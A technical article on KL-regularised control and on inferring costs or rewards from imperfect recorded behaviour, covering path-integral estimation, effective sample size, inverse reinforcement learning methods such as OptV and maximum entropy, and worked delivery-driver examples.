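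An agent that acted on these values would take foolish risks. It would prefer the coin, at an apparent cost of 0.566, to a certain cost of 0.8. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) describes the general pattern, in which one very good outcome dominates the average even if very bad outcomes are likely. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes this pattern to the implied transition probabilities, which favour good outcomes. For the coin, the normalised weights give cost 0 a probability of 88%, as if the agent could bias the toss.

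The formula is exact in the problems for which Todorov designed it. In *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*, Dvijotham and Todorov (2012) state the condition as interchangeability, meaning that anything the controller can bring about could also happen by chance, and vice versa. A motor whose noise acts through the same joint as its commands may satisfy this condition. Roadworks that divert a delivery van do not, because the driver can't prevent them. Dvijotham and Todorov also show that the same equations describe an agent whose choices are random but have deterministic results.

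The remedy is to use the state-by-state equations behind the identity. The equation for Q takes an ordinary average over what the environment might do, and the equation for V takes an exponentiated average over what the agent might do. The analyst estimates p(x′|x,a) by counting recorded transitions, then works backwards from the terminal states. For the coin, Q is 1, so V is 1. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) separates agent and environment in the same way, with optimisation changing the probabilities of actions but not those of the environment. Total costs are no longer enough for this calculation, which needs recorded actions and either repeated visits to the same states or a model that generalises between them.

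The remedy also needs far less data than an accurate estimate of the optimistic value would. Imagine a trip that costs 20, except that with probability exp(−20) it costs nothing. At λ = 1 that exception lowers the path-integral value from 20 to 19.3, but it occurs about once in 485 million trips. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, shows that the number of samples needed to learn the optimistic recursion can grow exponentially with H/λ, where H is the effective horizon and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. For the state-by-state equations, a policy within ε of the optimum takes on the order of

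K H³ / (ε × max(ε, λ))

samples when ε is small, up to logarithmic factors, where K is the number of state–action pairs. Once ε is smaller than λ, halving it only doubles the data required instead of quadrupling it. Liu's explanation is that when the errors in Q fall below the temperature, the resulting loss becomes proportional to their squares.

That result assumes the learner can sample any state–action pair. In *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, Liu (2026) proves a lower bound for a fixed set of recordings, which has an additional factor C. C is the largest ratio, over all state–action pairs, of how often the optimal policy visits a pair to how often the recordings contain it. Liu also gives an algorithm that essentially attains the bound when the temperature λ is at least 1.4H, which is rather high. Poor recordings therefore remain usable, but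 the amount of data needed grows in proportion to C.

### How many recordings really count

Two of the eight trips in the table carried 91% of the weight. The *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw² for weights w₁, …, w_N, measures this concentration. It equals N if all the weights are equal and 1 if a single trajectory has all the weight. For normalised weights, whose average is 1, it is close to N/E[w²], where E[w²] is their second moment. *ProxPI* (2026), which proposes a sampling-based controller, writes the second moment as 1 + χ², where χ² is the variance of the normalised weights.

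In the two-exit example with an even split, the normalised weights are 1.762 for L and 0.238 for R. Their second moment is (1.762² + 0.238²)/2 = 1.58. If a trajectory consists of ten independent such decisions, its weight is the product of ten of these weights, and the second moment is 1.58¹⁰, or about 97. Ten thousand trajectories then have an effective sample size of about 100.

| λ | Second moment per decision | Effective trajectories out of 10,000 after ten decisions |
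|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.00 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.93 | 14 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 103 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1,400 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 9,100 |

At the lowest temperature, only trajectories that take L all ten times matter, and these are one in 1,024 of the recordings. Kappen and Ruiz identify the same difficulty in their method, where a small λ lets one trajectory outweigh all the others.

With a hundred effective trajectories and λ = 1, the estimate of V for the ten decisions has a standard error of about 0.1, on a true value of 15.66, which is accurate enough for some purposes. With twenty decisions, however, 10,000 recordings provide only about one effective trajectory. The estimate then tends to be too high, because the rare, low-cost trajectories are the most likely to be missing.

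The recorded policy matters as much as the trajectory's length. For the agent that took L only 20% of the time, the second moment of the ratio of optimal to recorded probabilities is 3.90 per decision. Over ten decisions it reaches about 800,000, so 10,000 of that agent's trajectories are worth less than a single optimal one. This growth is usually called the "curse of the horizon" (*Stable Asynchrony*, 2026). *Sample complexity of variance-reduced policy gradient* (2026) notes that with some policies the variance of the weights can be infinite.

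The problem can be severe in medical records. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluated treatment policies for stroke patients by weighting the recorded decisions. In one analysis of 44,894 patients, the effective number was 93.6, and the largest weight was close to 10¹⁵. These weights were also produced by multiplying ratios, although they compared a learned policy with the doctors' decisions and involved no exponentiated costs.

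Some of this loss is avoidable if the ten decisions take place at ten states that the analyst can recognise. Z-learning or the state-by-state equations can then estimate each decision from all 10,000 recordings, so the errors add instead of multiplying, and the standard error of V falls from about 0.1 to 0.024. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kuhn and Sutter, 2025) describes doubly robust methods, another compromise for evaluating a given policy. These methods start from a fitted model of the value and use importance weights only to correct the model's remaining errors, which generally lowers the variance.

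### Why fixed recordings can't be improved by resampling

Williams and colleagues compare sampling from an uncontrolled system to switching on a machine and waiting for its noise to produce something interesting. When new trajectories are available, *adaptive importance sampling* does better by improving the controller that generates them. Kappen and Ruiz start with any controller, weight its trajectories, and adjust the controller to produce the heavily weighted ones more often. They then collect new trajectories with the adjusted controller and repeat. As the controller approaches the optimum, the weights become more equal and each trajectory becomes more informative.

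They tested this on a simulated pendulum that has to swing upright and balance. The effective sample size rose to about 80% of the trajectories. The solution they present took 1,000 updates with 500 new trajectories each, or half a million simulated attempts. *Path Integral Value Matching for Linear Quadratic Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) uses Girsanov's theorem to fit a value function from controlled trajectories and proves the related result that the bound on the variance shrinks as the sampling policy nears the optimum.

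A fixed set of recordings permits only the first round, because the adjusted controller never ran and so has no trajectories. Reweighting the old trajectories to imitate it doesn't help, because the ratio of the adjusted to the recorded policy, multiplied by the ratio of the optimal to the adjusted policy, is the original ratio of the optimal to the recorded policy. *TeamTR* (2026) measured the effect of reusing old samples when training a team of three language-model agents. The effective share of the old samples was 42% after one agent's update and 18% after two, so the method collects new samples after each update. An analyst with only recordings could train a simulator on them and sample from it, but the answer would depend on the simulator's errors.

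Some controllers work well with very few effective samples. In *Finite-Sample Closed-Loop Stability of Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026), a controller simulated 500 trajectories at every step and kept the system stable with an effective sample size of only about 0.3%, or 1.5 trajectories. Such a controller only has to find a reasonable next action, and it can correct a bad one at the following step with new samples. An estimate of V from recordings can't be corrected this way, so the controller's stability is weak evidence that 1.5 effective trajectories would give an accurate value.

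### When the cost is only an estimate

All these methods take the cost as given, so if it was inferred from behaviour, its errors carry over into V. If the inferred cost is wrong by at most ε at each step and trajectories last T steps, the total cost of any trajectory is wrong by at most Tε. Its exponentiated cost is then wrong by at most a factor of exp(Tε/λ) in either direction, and so is the average of the exponentiated costs. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −λ turns this factor into an error of at most Tε in V, whatever the temperature λ.

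The weights are much more sensitive than V to errors in the inferred cost. A trajectory's normalised weight is its exponentiated cost divided by the average, and the two can be wrong in opposite directions, so the weight can change by a factor of up to exp(2Tε/λ). With ten steps and an error of 0.1 per step, V changes by at most 1, but a single trajectory's weight can change by a factor of 7.4 at λ = 1 and 485 million at λ = 0.1. The value computed from an inferred cost can therefore be fairly accurate even when the weights are quite misleading about which recordings resemble optimal behaviour. The worst case requires errors that favour one trajectory over the rest. If the inferred cost is too high by the same total on every trajectory from x, V changes by that amount and the weights stay the same.

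For someone acting on the result, the loss from following the wrong policy matters more than the error in V. In the paper on offline data, Liu bounds this loss for an inferred cost that is never below the true one. The policy that is optimal for the inferred cost loses at most twice the average of min(Z²/λ, Z) over trajectories of the truly optimal policy, where Z is the total overstatement of the cost along a trajectory. With λ = 1 and a total overstatement of at most 0.1, V may be wrong by 0.1, but the policy loses at most 0.02.

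## Can the cost be inferred if every recording is non-optimal?

An analyst can't infer the cost from the recordings alone. The cost determines the optimal policy but not the reference policy b, so recordings of b contain no information about it. The analyst also needs an assumption, or further data, about how the agent's behaviour depends on the cost.

### Why behaviour alone leaves the cost free

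Suppose the analyst has unlimited recordings and so knows b exactly. Pick any bounded cost c(x,a) and solve the optimality equations for V and Q, with a discount below 1 or trajectories that end. Then define

π*(a|x) = b(a|x) exp( (V(x) − Q(x,a)) / λ )

These probabilities sum to 1 because V(x) = −λ log Σ_a b(a|x) exp(−Q(x,a)/λ). π* is the optimal policy for c relative to b, by the derivation of the identity. Since c was arbitrary, every cost has an optimal policy relative to the same b. The probability of the recordings depends only on b and the transition probabilities, so it is the same for every cost, and the recordings leave any prior over costs unchanged.

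The recordings leave the optimal policy and its value equally open. Take any policy π that uses the same actions as b, and any function V that agrees with the terminal costs. The cost

c(x,a) = V(x) − γ E[V(x′)] − λ log( π(a|x) / b(a|x) )

makes π optimal and V its value.

At junction B, for example, the delivery driver splits evenly between the bridge and the detour. Let λ be 1 minute. If the bridge takes 3 minutes and the detour takes 11, the optimal driver takes the bridge 99.97% of the time and V(B) is 3.7. If both take 7 minutes, the optimal driver splits evenly and V(B) is 7. If the detour takes 3 minutes and the bridge takes 11, the optimal driver almost always takes the detour. The recorded trips fit all three cases equally well, even if there are a million of them.

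The cost is more ambiguous when every recording is non-optimal than in the case Ng and Russell described, where many rewards explain the same optimal behaviour. Recordings of an optimal agent at least rule out the costs under which its choices would be mistakes.

### Inferring the goal and the irrationality together

Perhaps the analyst could infer both what the agent wants and how it falls short. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) treat both as unknown in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a *planner* p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. An observer who knows the policy π looks for pairs (p, R) with p(R) = π.

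Every reward function belongs to such a pair, because one possible planner produces π whatever the reward. This is a serious problem for an assistant that wants to act on the agent's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and others to point out that, for any policy the assistant adopts, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest possible regret. Regret is the shortfall from the best achievable result. Watching an optimal agent in many environments can narrow down its reward, but this doesn't necessarily work when the agent's rationality is also unknown.

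When many explanations fit the same behaviour, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. Consider a driver who always takes the detour. The driver may want nothing and follow a fixed habit, may want only to do exactly what they do at each junction, or may hate doing exactly that and always pick the option they hate most. A short program can construct each explanation from the driver's policy. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to produce the policy, so these three are close to the shortest possible.

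Preferring the simplest explanation also doesn't determine the sign of the reward. An agent that wants to arrive early and plans fairly well behaves exactly like one that wants to arrive late and plans badly in the corresponding way. The two explanations are about equally simple because they differ by little more than two minus signs, one on the reward and one on the planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that the explanation a sensible person would give is more complex than the degenerate ones. It would have to include, for instance, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate and for wine. Judgements of what is irrational also vary between cultures, and a person may change theirs after hearing an argument.

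This step is weaker than the others, and the paper presents it as a conjecture. A sensible explanation may be long and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. If the driver's brain represents a destination and searches for routes, the shortest program might do the same, and the degenerate explanations would then be slightly longer. An argument like the paper's would also imply that simplicity can't separate the laws of physics from the initial state of the universe, since one could always propose a law that exactly this history happens. On the other hand, a brain may have no component that corresponds to a reward function, in which case the shortest program needn't divide into a goal and a planner. The argument about the sign, which does not depend on this step, seems to me the hardest part of the paper to answer.

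They conclude that the analyst needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that can't be inferred from observation. In the KL-charged problem, the choice of reference policy is one such assumption.

### The reference decides what counts as a preference

Suppose an agent goes left 70% of the time and right 30%, and the task then ends. The analyst assumes that this behaviour is optimal relative to some reference b, with the charge included. Applying the identity to each action and subtracting gives

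Q(right) − Q(left) = λ [ log(0.7/0.3) − log( b(left)/b(right) ) ]

| Reference probability of left | Q(right) − Q(left) | Inferred preference |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.85λ | Left |
| 70% | 0 | None |
| 90% | −1.35λ | Right |

All three rows fit the recordings perfectly. In the last row, an agent that would go left 90% of the time without any incentive has accepted a penalty to reduce this to 70%, so it must prefer right.

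A uniform reference depends on how the analyst lists the actions, so it isn't neutral. If the left road has two lanes and the analyst counts each lane as a separate action, a uniform reference assigns left a probability of two thirds. The inferred preference for left then falls from 0.85λ to 0.15λ. Methods that reward a policy's randomness, measured by its entropy, also use a uniform reference implicitly, because entropy equals a constant minus the KL divergence from the uniform policy.

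*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) includes the reference policy among the parameters of a KL-penalized planner, alongside the utility function, the temperature and the agent's knowledge of the environment. It distinguishes the parameters an analyst specifies from those inferred from the data. If the analyst infers both the reference and the cost from the data, setting the reference b equal to the recorded policy always fits, which again leaves the cost undetermined. The analyst therefore has to get the reference from another source. For a physical system it could be the motion without control, and for a driver it might be trips made on days without deliveries.

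### Noisy choices against a known reference

Once the analyst has a reference that differs from the recorded policy μ, they can estimate cost differences from how often the agent makes mistakes. Suppose the driver takes the bridge on 90 of 100 trips, and the analyst assumes noisy choices around a uniform reference. The estimated cost of the detour is then λ log 9, or about 2.2λ, higher than that of the bridge. The standard error is 0.33λ, almost entirely because the driver took the detour only 10 times. The difference is 2.2 minutes if λ = 1 minute and about 8 minutes if λ = 3.6 minutes, so the analyst also needs to know λ, the noise level of the driver's choices.

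*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) shows why the mistakes matter by comparing two kinds of agent that improve while an observer watches. A *no-regret* learner's average shortfall per step tends to zero. A *Boltzmann* learner chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(β × estimated reward), where β corresponds to 1/λ, and its estimates converge to the true rewards.

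Suppose a no-regret learner always takes the same action. This is optimal whether all actions have the same reward or only that action has any. The observer can't tell these cases apart, so in the worst case the total error in the inferred rewards grows in proportion to the number of steps T. But the best action is easy to find. With rewards between 0 and 1, an observer who always guesses that the learner's last action was the best has a total shortfall of at most 1 plus the limit on the learner's regret.

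For a Boltzmann learner, the observer can take logarithms of the action frequencies and divide by β. If the learner's total estimation error grows as √T, the observer's grows at the same rate up to a logarithmic factor, so the average error per step tends to zero. The error bound is inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest action, so an agent that almost never errs provides little information about how costly its errors would be.

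The result extends to problems with many states, but the method assumes that the action values at each state have a fixed sum, so it recovers the differences between action values but not the level of V. The model also differs slightly from the one with a KL penalty, because the learner's action values are calculated as if every later choice were perfect.

### Two recordings of an agent that is still learning

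A change in behaviour can reveal a cost that neither the earlier nor the later behaviour reveals alone. Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, consider an agent that evaluates its current policy π₁ and then adopts an improved policy π₂. They assume *soft policy improvement*, in which the new policy minimises the old policy's action costs plus a charge for departing from uniform behaviour. With b uniform,

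π₂(a|x) ∝ b(a|x) exp( −Q₁(x,a)/λ )

Here Q₁ is the cost of taking an action and then following π₁, including later penalties. The log ratio of π₂ to b therefore gives the advantages of actions under π₁, up to a function of the state. It doesn't yet give the optimal advantages. If the learner were instead penalized for departing from its own previous policy, the ratio of π₂ to π₁ would contain the same information.

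The delivery driver starts with an even split at both junctions, and λ is 1 minute. From A, the high street then averages a minute longer than the ring road, as before. After one improvement, the driver takes the ring road 73% of the time at A and the bridge 99.97% of the time at B. An analyst who assumed this second policy was optimal would conclude that the ring road is a minute faster, but the best route by the high street is three minutes faster than the ring road.

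To correct this, write Q₁ = −λ log(π₂/b) + g(x), where g is an unknown function of the state. Q₁ also obeys the recursion for evaluating π₁:

Q₁(x,a) = c(x,a) + γ E[ Σ_a′ π₁(a′|x′) ( Q₁(x′,a′) + λ log( π₁(a′|x′)/b(a′|x′) ) ) ]

Substituting the expression for Q₁ on both sides and solving for the cost gives

c(x,a) = −λ log( π₂(a|x)/b(a|x) ) − λγ E[ KL(π₁‖π₂) at x′ ] + g(x) − γ E[g(x′)]

The two terms in g are potential shaping, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so the analyst can drop them. What remains contains only the two observed policies, λ, γ and the transition probabilities. For the driver, it gives these totals from A:

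| Route from A | True minutes | Recovered total | Difference from the ring road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road | 10 | −0.38 | 0 |
| High street and bridge | 7 | −3.38 | −3 |
| High street and detour | 15 | 4.62 | +5 |

Every recovered total is 10.38 minutes too low, but the differences between totals are exact. Solving the forward problem with these costs gives the optimal policy, although neither recording contained it.

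Jacq and colleagues tested the exact formula in a small grid world. The learner's two policies scored −19.7 and 0.72, and an agent trained on the recovered reward reached the maximum of 5.68. In a harder test, the observer received only 1,000 state–action pairs after each update, and some of the learners didn't improve in the assumed way.

| How the learner improved | Updates observed | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
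|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy iteration, as assumed | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps towards the optimum | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The observer did better than three of the four learners. It scored slightly lower than the Q-learning learner, but the difference is well within the variation between runs. This is good evidence that the method tolerates some errors in the assumed learning rule, at least in a small problem where the observer knows when each update happens.

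Later methods model other learning rules. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), the observer sees the policy's parameters after each update as well as trajectories from each policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) requires only trajectories, but assumes the agent follows the gradient of its expected reward with a small, known learning rate. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, this gradient is linear in the weights, so each update provides linear equations for them. Assuming a known learning rate is reasonable for a software agent but hard to justify for a person. The 2026 results of Abdel Sadek and colleagues hold for any update rule under which the agent's regret or estimation error grows slowly enough.

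### Rankings of the recordings

Someone other than the agent may be able to tell which of two recordings is better. The usual model of such comparisons resembles the noisy-choice model, but applies it to the judge. If trips 1 and 2 have total costs C₁ and C₂, and η measures the judge's noise, then

P(trip 1 ranked above trip 2) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −(C₂ − C₁)/η ) )

The driver's policy doesn't appear in this formula, so the driver can be arbitrarily irrational. If a dispatcher ranks the 7-minute trip above the 10-minute trip 95% of the time, the inferred difference is η log 19, or about 2.9η. If the dispatcher never makes a mistake, we can infer only the order of the trips. The three routes from A could then take 7, 10 and 15 minutes or 1, 2 and 3 minutes, which imply different values of V.

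Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, trained a neural network on ranked pairs in this way, then trained a new policy on the inferred reward. In Atari games and simulated robot tasks, the new policy often scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration. A policy trained this way can exceed the demonstrations only if the inferred reward remains accurate for behaviour better than any the judge ranked, and the rankings provide no test of that accuracy.

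### A limit on how far the agent falls short

An analyst who can't model the agent's mistakes may still be willing to assume a limit on the total loss they cause. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* both use such limits to exclude rewards. At junction B, if the roads differ by d minutes, an even split takes d/2 minutes longer on average than always taking the faster road. A limit of 4 minutes therefore implies that d is at most 8, but doesn't determine which road is faster. If a driver takes the bridge 90% of the time and the limit is 1 minute, the bridge could be up to 10 minutes faster than the detour, but at most 1.1 minutes slower.

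When no limit is available, the analyst can look for a cost that makes the agent's shortfall small. This isn't enough by itself, because a cost of zero everywhere makes the shortfall zero for any agent. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, therefore start from a prior guess ĉ and minimise

w ‖c − ĉ‖² + (cost of the recorded policy under c) − (lowest achievable cost under c)

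where w is the weight given to the prior. Suppose the prior for the bridge and the detour is 3 and 11 minutes and the driver splits evenly. The inferred difference is then 8 − 1/(2w) minutes, or zero if w is below 1/16. With w = 0.1, the bridge is 3 minutes faster. If the prior had the times reversed, the same recordings would make the detour 3 minutes faster. The prior determines the direction, and the recordings only pull the estimate towards indifference.

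Junca and Leiva tested the method on a shop that orders stock for uncertain demand. The recorded manager greatly overestimated the cost of storage and so kept too little stock.

| | Ordering cost | Storage cost | Selling price |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0.5 | 15 |
| Manager's belief | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Prior guess | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| Recovered | 3.4 | 2.3 | 14.1 |

The resulting policy matched the optimal one except at the five highest stock levels, which is much better than the manager's policy, but the prior guess was already fairly close to the truth. The recovered storage cost was further from the truth than the guess, having moved towards the manager's mistaken belief. In a separate test with recordings of an optimal manager, the error in the recovered cost still grew as the prior became less accurate.

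*Inverse Stochastic Control via Generalized Schrödinger Problems* (Nakano, 2026) minimises the same shortfall for systems that move continuously, but restricts the possible costs instead of adding a prior term. In one version, the analyst knows that control effort costs |u|² per unit of time and infers only a cost on the final position. Nakano proves that the smallest achievable shortfall equals the effort the agent spent minus the least effort that would have produced the same distribution of final positions. Finding that least effort is *Schrödinger's bridge problem*. The least effort is twice a KL divergence from uncontrolled motion, which connects this problem to the charged problems above.

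Suppose a controller has one unit of time to shift a noisy system by one unit. A steady push of 1 costs 1. If the recorded controller pushes with strength 2 for half the time and then stops, the final distribution is the same but the effort costs 2. No cost on the final position can explain the extra effort, so the smallest shortfall is 1. The method therefore treats the final positions as intended and the extra effort as a mistake. This normative assumption is reasonable for many tasks but would be wrong for an agent with a reason to hurry. Nakano leaves general uniqueness and numerical tests to future work, and the recordings in the one worked example that recovers a parameter come from an optimal controller.

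### A few good recordings among many poor ones

A depot with records of both an ordinary and an expert driver can estimate the likelihood ratio directly, but the smaller sample limits the precision. Suppose it has thousands of ordinary trips through A but only ten expert ones, nine of them by the high street. The inferred difference between the roads then has a standard error of about 1.05λ, nearly all of it from the expert sample, so recording more ordinary trips would hardly reduce it.

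Poor recordings can help more if they come in groups and the analyst knows roughly how good each group is. *SPRINQL* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2024) fits action values to several groups at once and gives more weight to matching the better ones. This lets the weaker recordings inform the estimate in states that the experts never visited. The method assumes that the weaker groups still behave much as an expert would in those states, which a group's overall quality doesn't guarantee.

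### When the model of the agent is wrong

Some errors in the assumed model do little harm. If the analyst's λ is twice the true value, every inferred cost difference doubles, but the best policy without the charge stays the same. In their harder test, Jacq and colleagues set λ to 0.7 when the true value was 0.3. This error was mild because their formula is proportional to λ. Learners that did not follow the assumed update rule were a more demanding test.

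A wrong discount factor is more serious. Suppose the analyst uses γ′ instead of the true γ and picks a function h(x) to fill in the unknown values. The inferred cost is then h(x) − γ′E[h(x′)] − λ log(π*/b). The choice of h would be harmless shaping if the discount were right, but the wrong discount leaves an extra cost of (γ − γ′)E[h(x′)], which can favour one action over another. If γ is 0.99, γ′ is 0.98 and h differs by 100 between two possible next states, the error is 1 unit of cost at a single step.

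*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) finds that very mild misspecification of the model of the agent's behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. The analysis covers the standard models in the field, in which the agent is optimal, Boltzmann-rational or entropy-maximising.

Systematic mistakes are the most dangerous, because more data makes the wrong answer look more certain. Suppose the driver doesn't know that the bridge has opened and takes the detour on 20 trips. If the bridge is 8 minutes faster and λ is 1 minute, the noisy-choice model gives this sequence a probability below one in 10⁶⁹. The analyst would reject the true cost and infer a preference for the detour. The effect of a false belief doesn't average out over many trips as random errors do. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain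 Evans and others that found the same problem in models of human choices, where repeated suboptimal actions lead to wrong inferences.

Jarrett and colleagues allow for this by treating the agent's beliefs about its environment as separate parameters. The analyst can then attribute the detours to ignorance instead of preference, although the 20 trips fit both explanations. Telling the driver about the bridge and recording a few more trips would help distinguish them, but an analyst with a fixed set of recordings can't do that.

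## How can the value function be fitted directly when the passive dynamics are known?

In a physical system, the laws of motion may give the passive dynamics. For example, a pendulum with its motor switched off follows known equations. Dvijotham and Todorov designed OptV for linearly solvable MDPs whose passive dynamics p(y|x) are known. OptV fits the value function first and derives the cost from it. The temperature is 1, so V is in units of λ.

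### The likelihood of the recorded transitions

The data are transitions (x_n, y_n) sampled from the optimal controller. They needn't form complete trajectories. For any candidate V, the probability of moving from x to y is

π_V(y|x) = p(y|x) exp(−V(y)) / Σ_y′ p(y′|x) exp(−V(y′))

OptV looks for the V that makes the recorded transitions most probable. Minus the logarithm of their joint probability is

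L(V) = Σ_n V(y_n) + Σ_n log Σ_y p(y|x_n) exp(−V(y))

apart from the terms −log p(y_n|x_n), which do not depend on V. The first sum favours a low V at every state the agent moved to. The second sum opposes this, because lowering V(y) also raises the normaliser at every state from which the agent could have reached y.

L is convex in V, so any local minimum is a global one. The first sum is linear in V, and each term of the second is the logarithm of a weighted sum of exponentials, which is always convex. In terms of the desirability z = exp(−V), the same function is

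L(z) = −Σ_n log z(y_n) + Σ_n log Σ_y p(y|x_n) z(y)

Here the second sum contains logarithms of linear functions, which are concave, so L is not convex in z. Dvijotham and Todorov report that minimising over z was slower and prone to local minima. With a separate value for every state, changing from V to z can't create new minima, because it only relabels the same points. It can still slow an optimiser down, and new minima can appear if the analyst builds z from a few features.

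The fit needs only visit counts. Let a(y) be the number of recorded arrivals at y and b(x) the number of departures from x. Then

L(V) = Σ_y a(y) V(y) + Σ_x b(x) log Σ_y p(y|x) exp(−V(y))

Suppose the agent moved once from state 1 to state 3 and once from state 2 to state 4. If it had moved from 1 to 4 and from 2 to 3 instead, the joint probability would contain the same two values and the same two normalisers, and only the passive probabilities would differ. The pairing of starts and ends therefore carries no information about V, but it can reveal errors in p, because the probability of each pairing depends only on p once the counts of starts and ends are fixed.

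The derivative of L with respect to V(y) is a(y) − Σ_x b(x) π_V(y|x). This is zero at the minimum, so the expected number of arrivals at each state under the fitted policy equals the recorded number. Dvijotham and Todorov find the minimum with Newton's method.

### Reading off the cost

Once V is known, the Bellman equation gives the state cost directly:

q(x) = V(x) + log Σ_y p(y|x) exp(−V(y))

We can illustrate this by adding an earlier state A to the example in which S leads to exit L or exit R. A leads to S or to a third exit, M. All passive probabilities are ½. The analyst knows that L costs 0 and M costs 1, but not what S and R cost. Of 1,000 recorded trips from A, 638 end at M and 362 go to S. From S, 319 continue to L and 43 to R.

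Matching the expected and observed arrivals gives V(R) = log(319/43) = 2.00 and V(S) = 1 + log(638/362) = 1.57. The cost of S is then 1.57 + log(½ + ½ exp(−2.00)) = 1.00, the value assumed in the original example. The cost of A remains unknown, because no recorded transition arrives there and V(A) does not appear in L. The known exits also fix the level of V, which the ratio alone would not determine.

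When future costs are discounted by a factor γ, the same fit returns γV, and γV(y) replaces V(y) in the last term of the cost formula. For tasks that never end, where the agent minimises its average cost per step, that average appears in the formula as an added constant.

### Avoiding the repeated control problem

Methods that guess a cost and then adjust it are slow because a change in cost at one state affects the value of every state from which the agent might reach it. In maximum causal entropy, a popular method, every step of the fit requires repeating the soft Bellman update over all states and actions until it converges (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*). OptV avoids this propagation because a change in V(y) affects the policy only at states that lead directly to y.

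Dvijotham and Todorov also tried fitting the cost directly, in a variant they call OptQ. For complete trajectories k, the trajectory formula gives

L(q) = Σ_k [ Σ_t q(x_t) + log z(x₀) ]

This function is convex too. The desirability z(x₀) is an average of exp(−Σq) over passive trajectories, so log z(x₀) is again the logarithm of a weighted sum of exponentials. But the optimiser has to solve the linear Bellman equation for every q it tries in order to compute z(x₀).

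OptV and OptQ give identical answers when they fit a separate number for each state. When they fit weights on features instead, their answers generally differ, because V and q are related nonlinearly, and a V that is a weighted sum of a few features rarely corresponds to a q that is also such a sum. When good features for the cost are available, Dvijotham and Todorov suggest fitting V first and then choosing the cost weights by linear regression on the resulting q.

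The conditional choice probability method from economics, which Sanghvi and colleagues trace to work by Hotz and Miller in 1993, also avoids the repeated solving. The analyst estimates the agent's policy from its recorded choices, then uses the value under that estimated policy in place of the optimal value. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, this value is linear in the weights, so each step of the fit requires only a matrix multiplication. The method retains cost features, but its accuracy depends on how well the recordings determine the policy.

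### Maximum entropy as a special case

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, approached the problem from statistics. Suppose the recordings fix only the average features of a route, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. Many distributions over routes have the same averages. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the greatest entropy, since it expresses no preference beyond those averages. For deterministic problems, its probabilities are

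P(τ) ∝ exp( −Σ_t q(x_t) )

Dvijotham and Todorov looked for a control problem whose solution is this distribution. In a linearly solvable MDP, the optimal trajectory distribution is p*(τ) = p(τ) exp(−Σq)/z(x₀). This matches the earlier distribution when p(τ) is equal for all trajectories. They conclude that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning is OptQ with uniform passive dynamics. Both methods are slow because they sum over all possible continuations from every state at each step of the fit.

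Passive dynamics that are uniform at each fork can give equally good routes different probabilities. An example in the paper by Ziebart and colleagues has three equally good routes from A to B. One separates from the others at the first fork, and the remaining two separate at a second fork. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. Uniform passive dynamics give them ½, ¼ and ¼, and an optimal controller keeps these probabilities when the costs are equal. The two models agree only if each state's cost in the maximum-entropy model includes an extra log k, where k is the number of exits from the state. If a driver used all three routes equally often, OptV with uniform passive dynamics would therefore assign the second fork a cost log 2, or 0.69, lower than that of the direct road.

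Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. They described each route by 22 features and tested the model on 7,403 trips not used for fitting. The predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the route driven, compared with 72% for a model that predicts the fastest route. This is a useful improvement in predicting real, imperfect behaviour, but the comparison did not test the values behind the predicted routes.

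When transitions are random, the 2008 method uses an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on behaviour. The later maximum causal entropy method lets each action depend only on what has already happened. Osa and colleagues explain that this removes a bonus the earlier method gave to states with highly random outcomes. The uniform reference is also a problem in physical systems because, as Dvijotham and Todorov point out, these systems often have passive motion that a good controller exploits, such as the swing of a walking machine's leg.

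### Continuous states

A table with one value per state is impractical when the state is a position and a velocity. Dvijotham and Todorov's version for continuous states, OptVA, represents the value function as a weighted sum of smooth bumps:

V(x) = Σ_i w_i f_i(x; θ)

Each f_i is a Gaussian divided by the sum of all the Gaussians, and θ sets their positions and shapes. The passive dynamics come from the equations of motion. Under these dynamics, the next state after a short time step has a Gaussian distribution centred where the system would drift without control.

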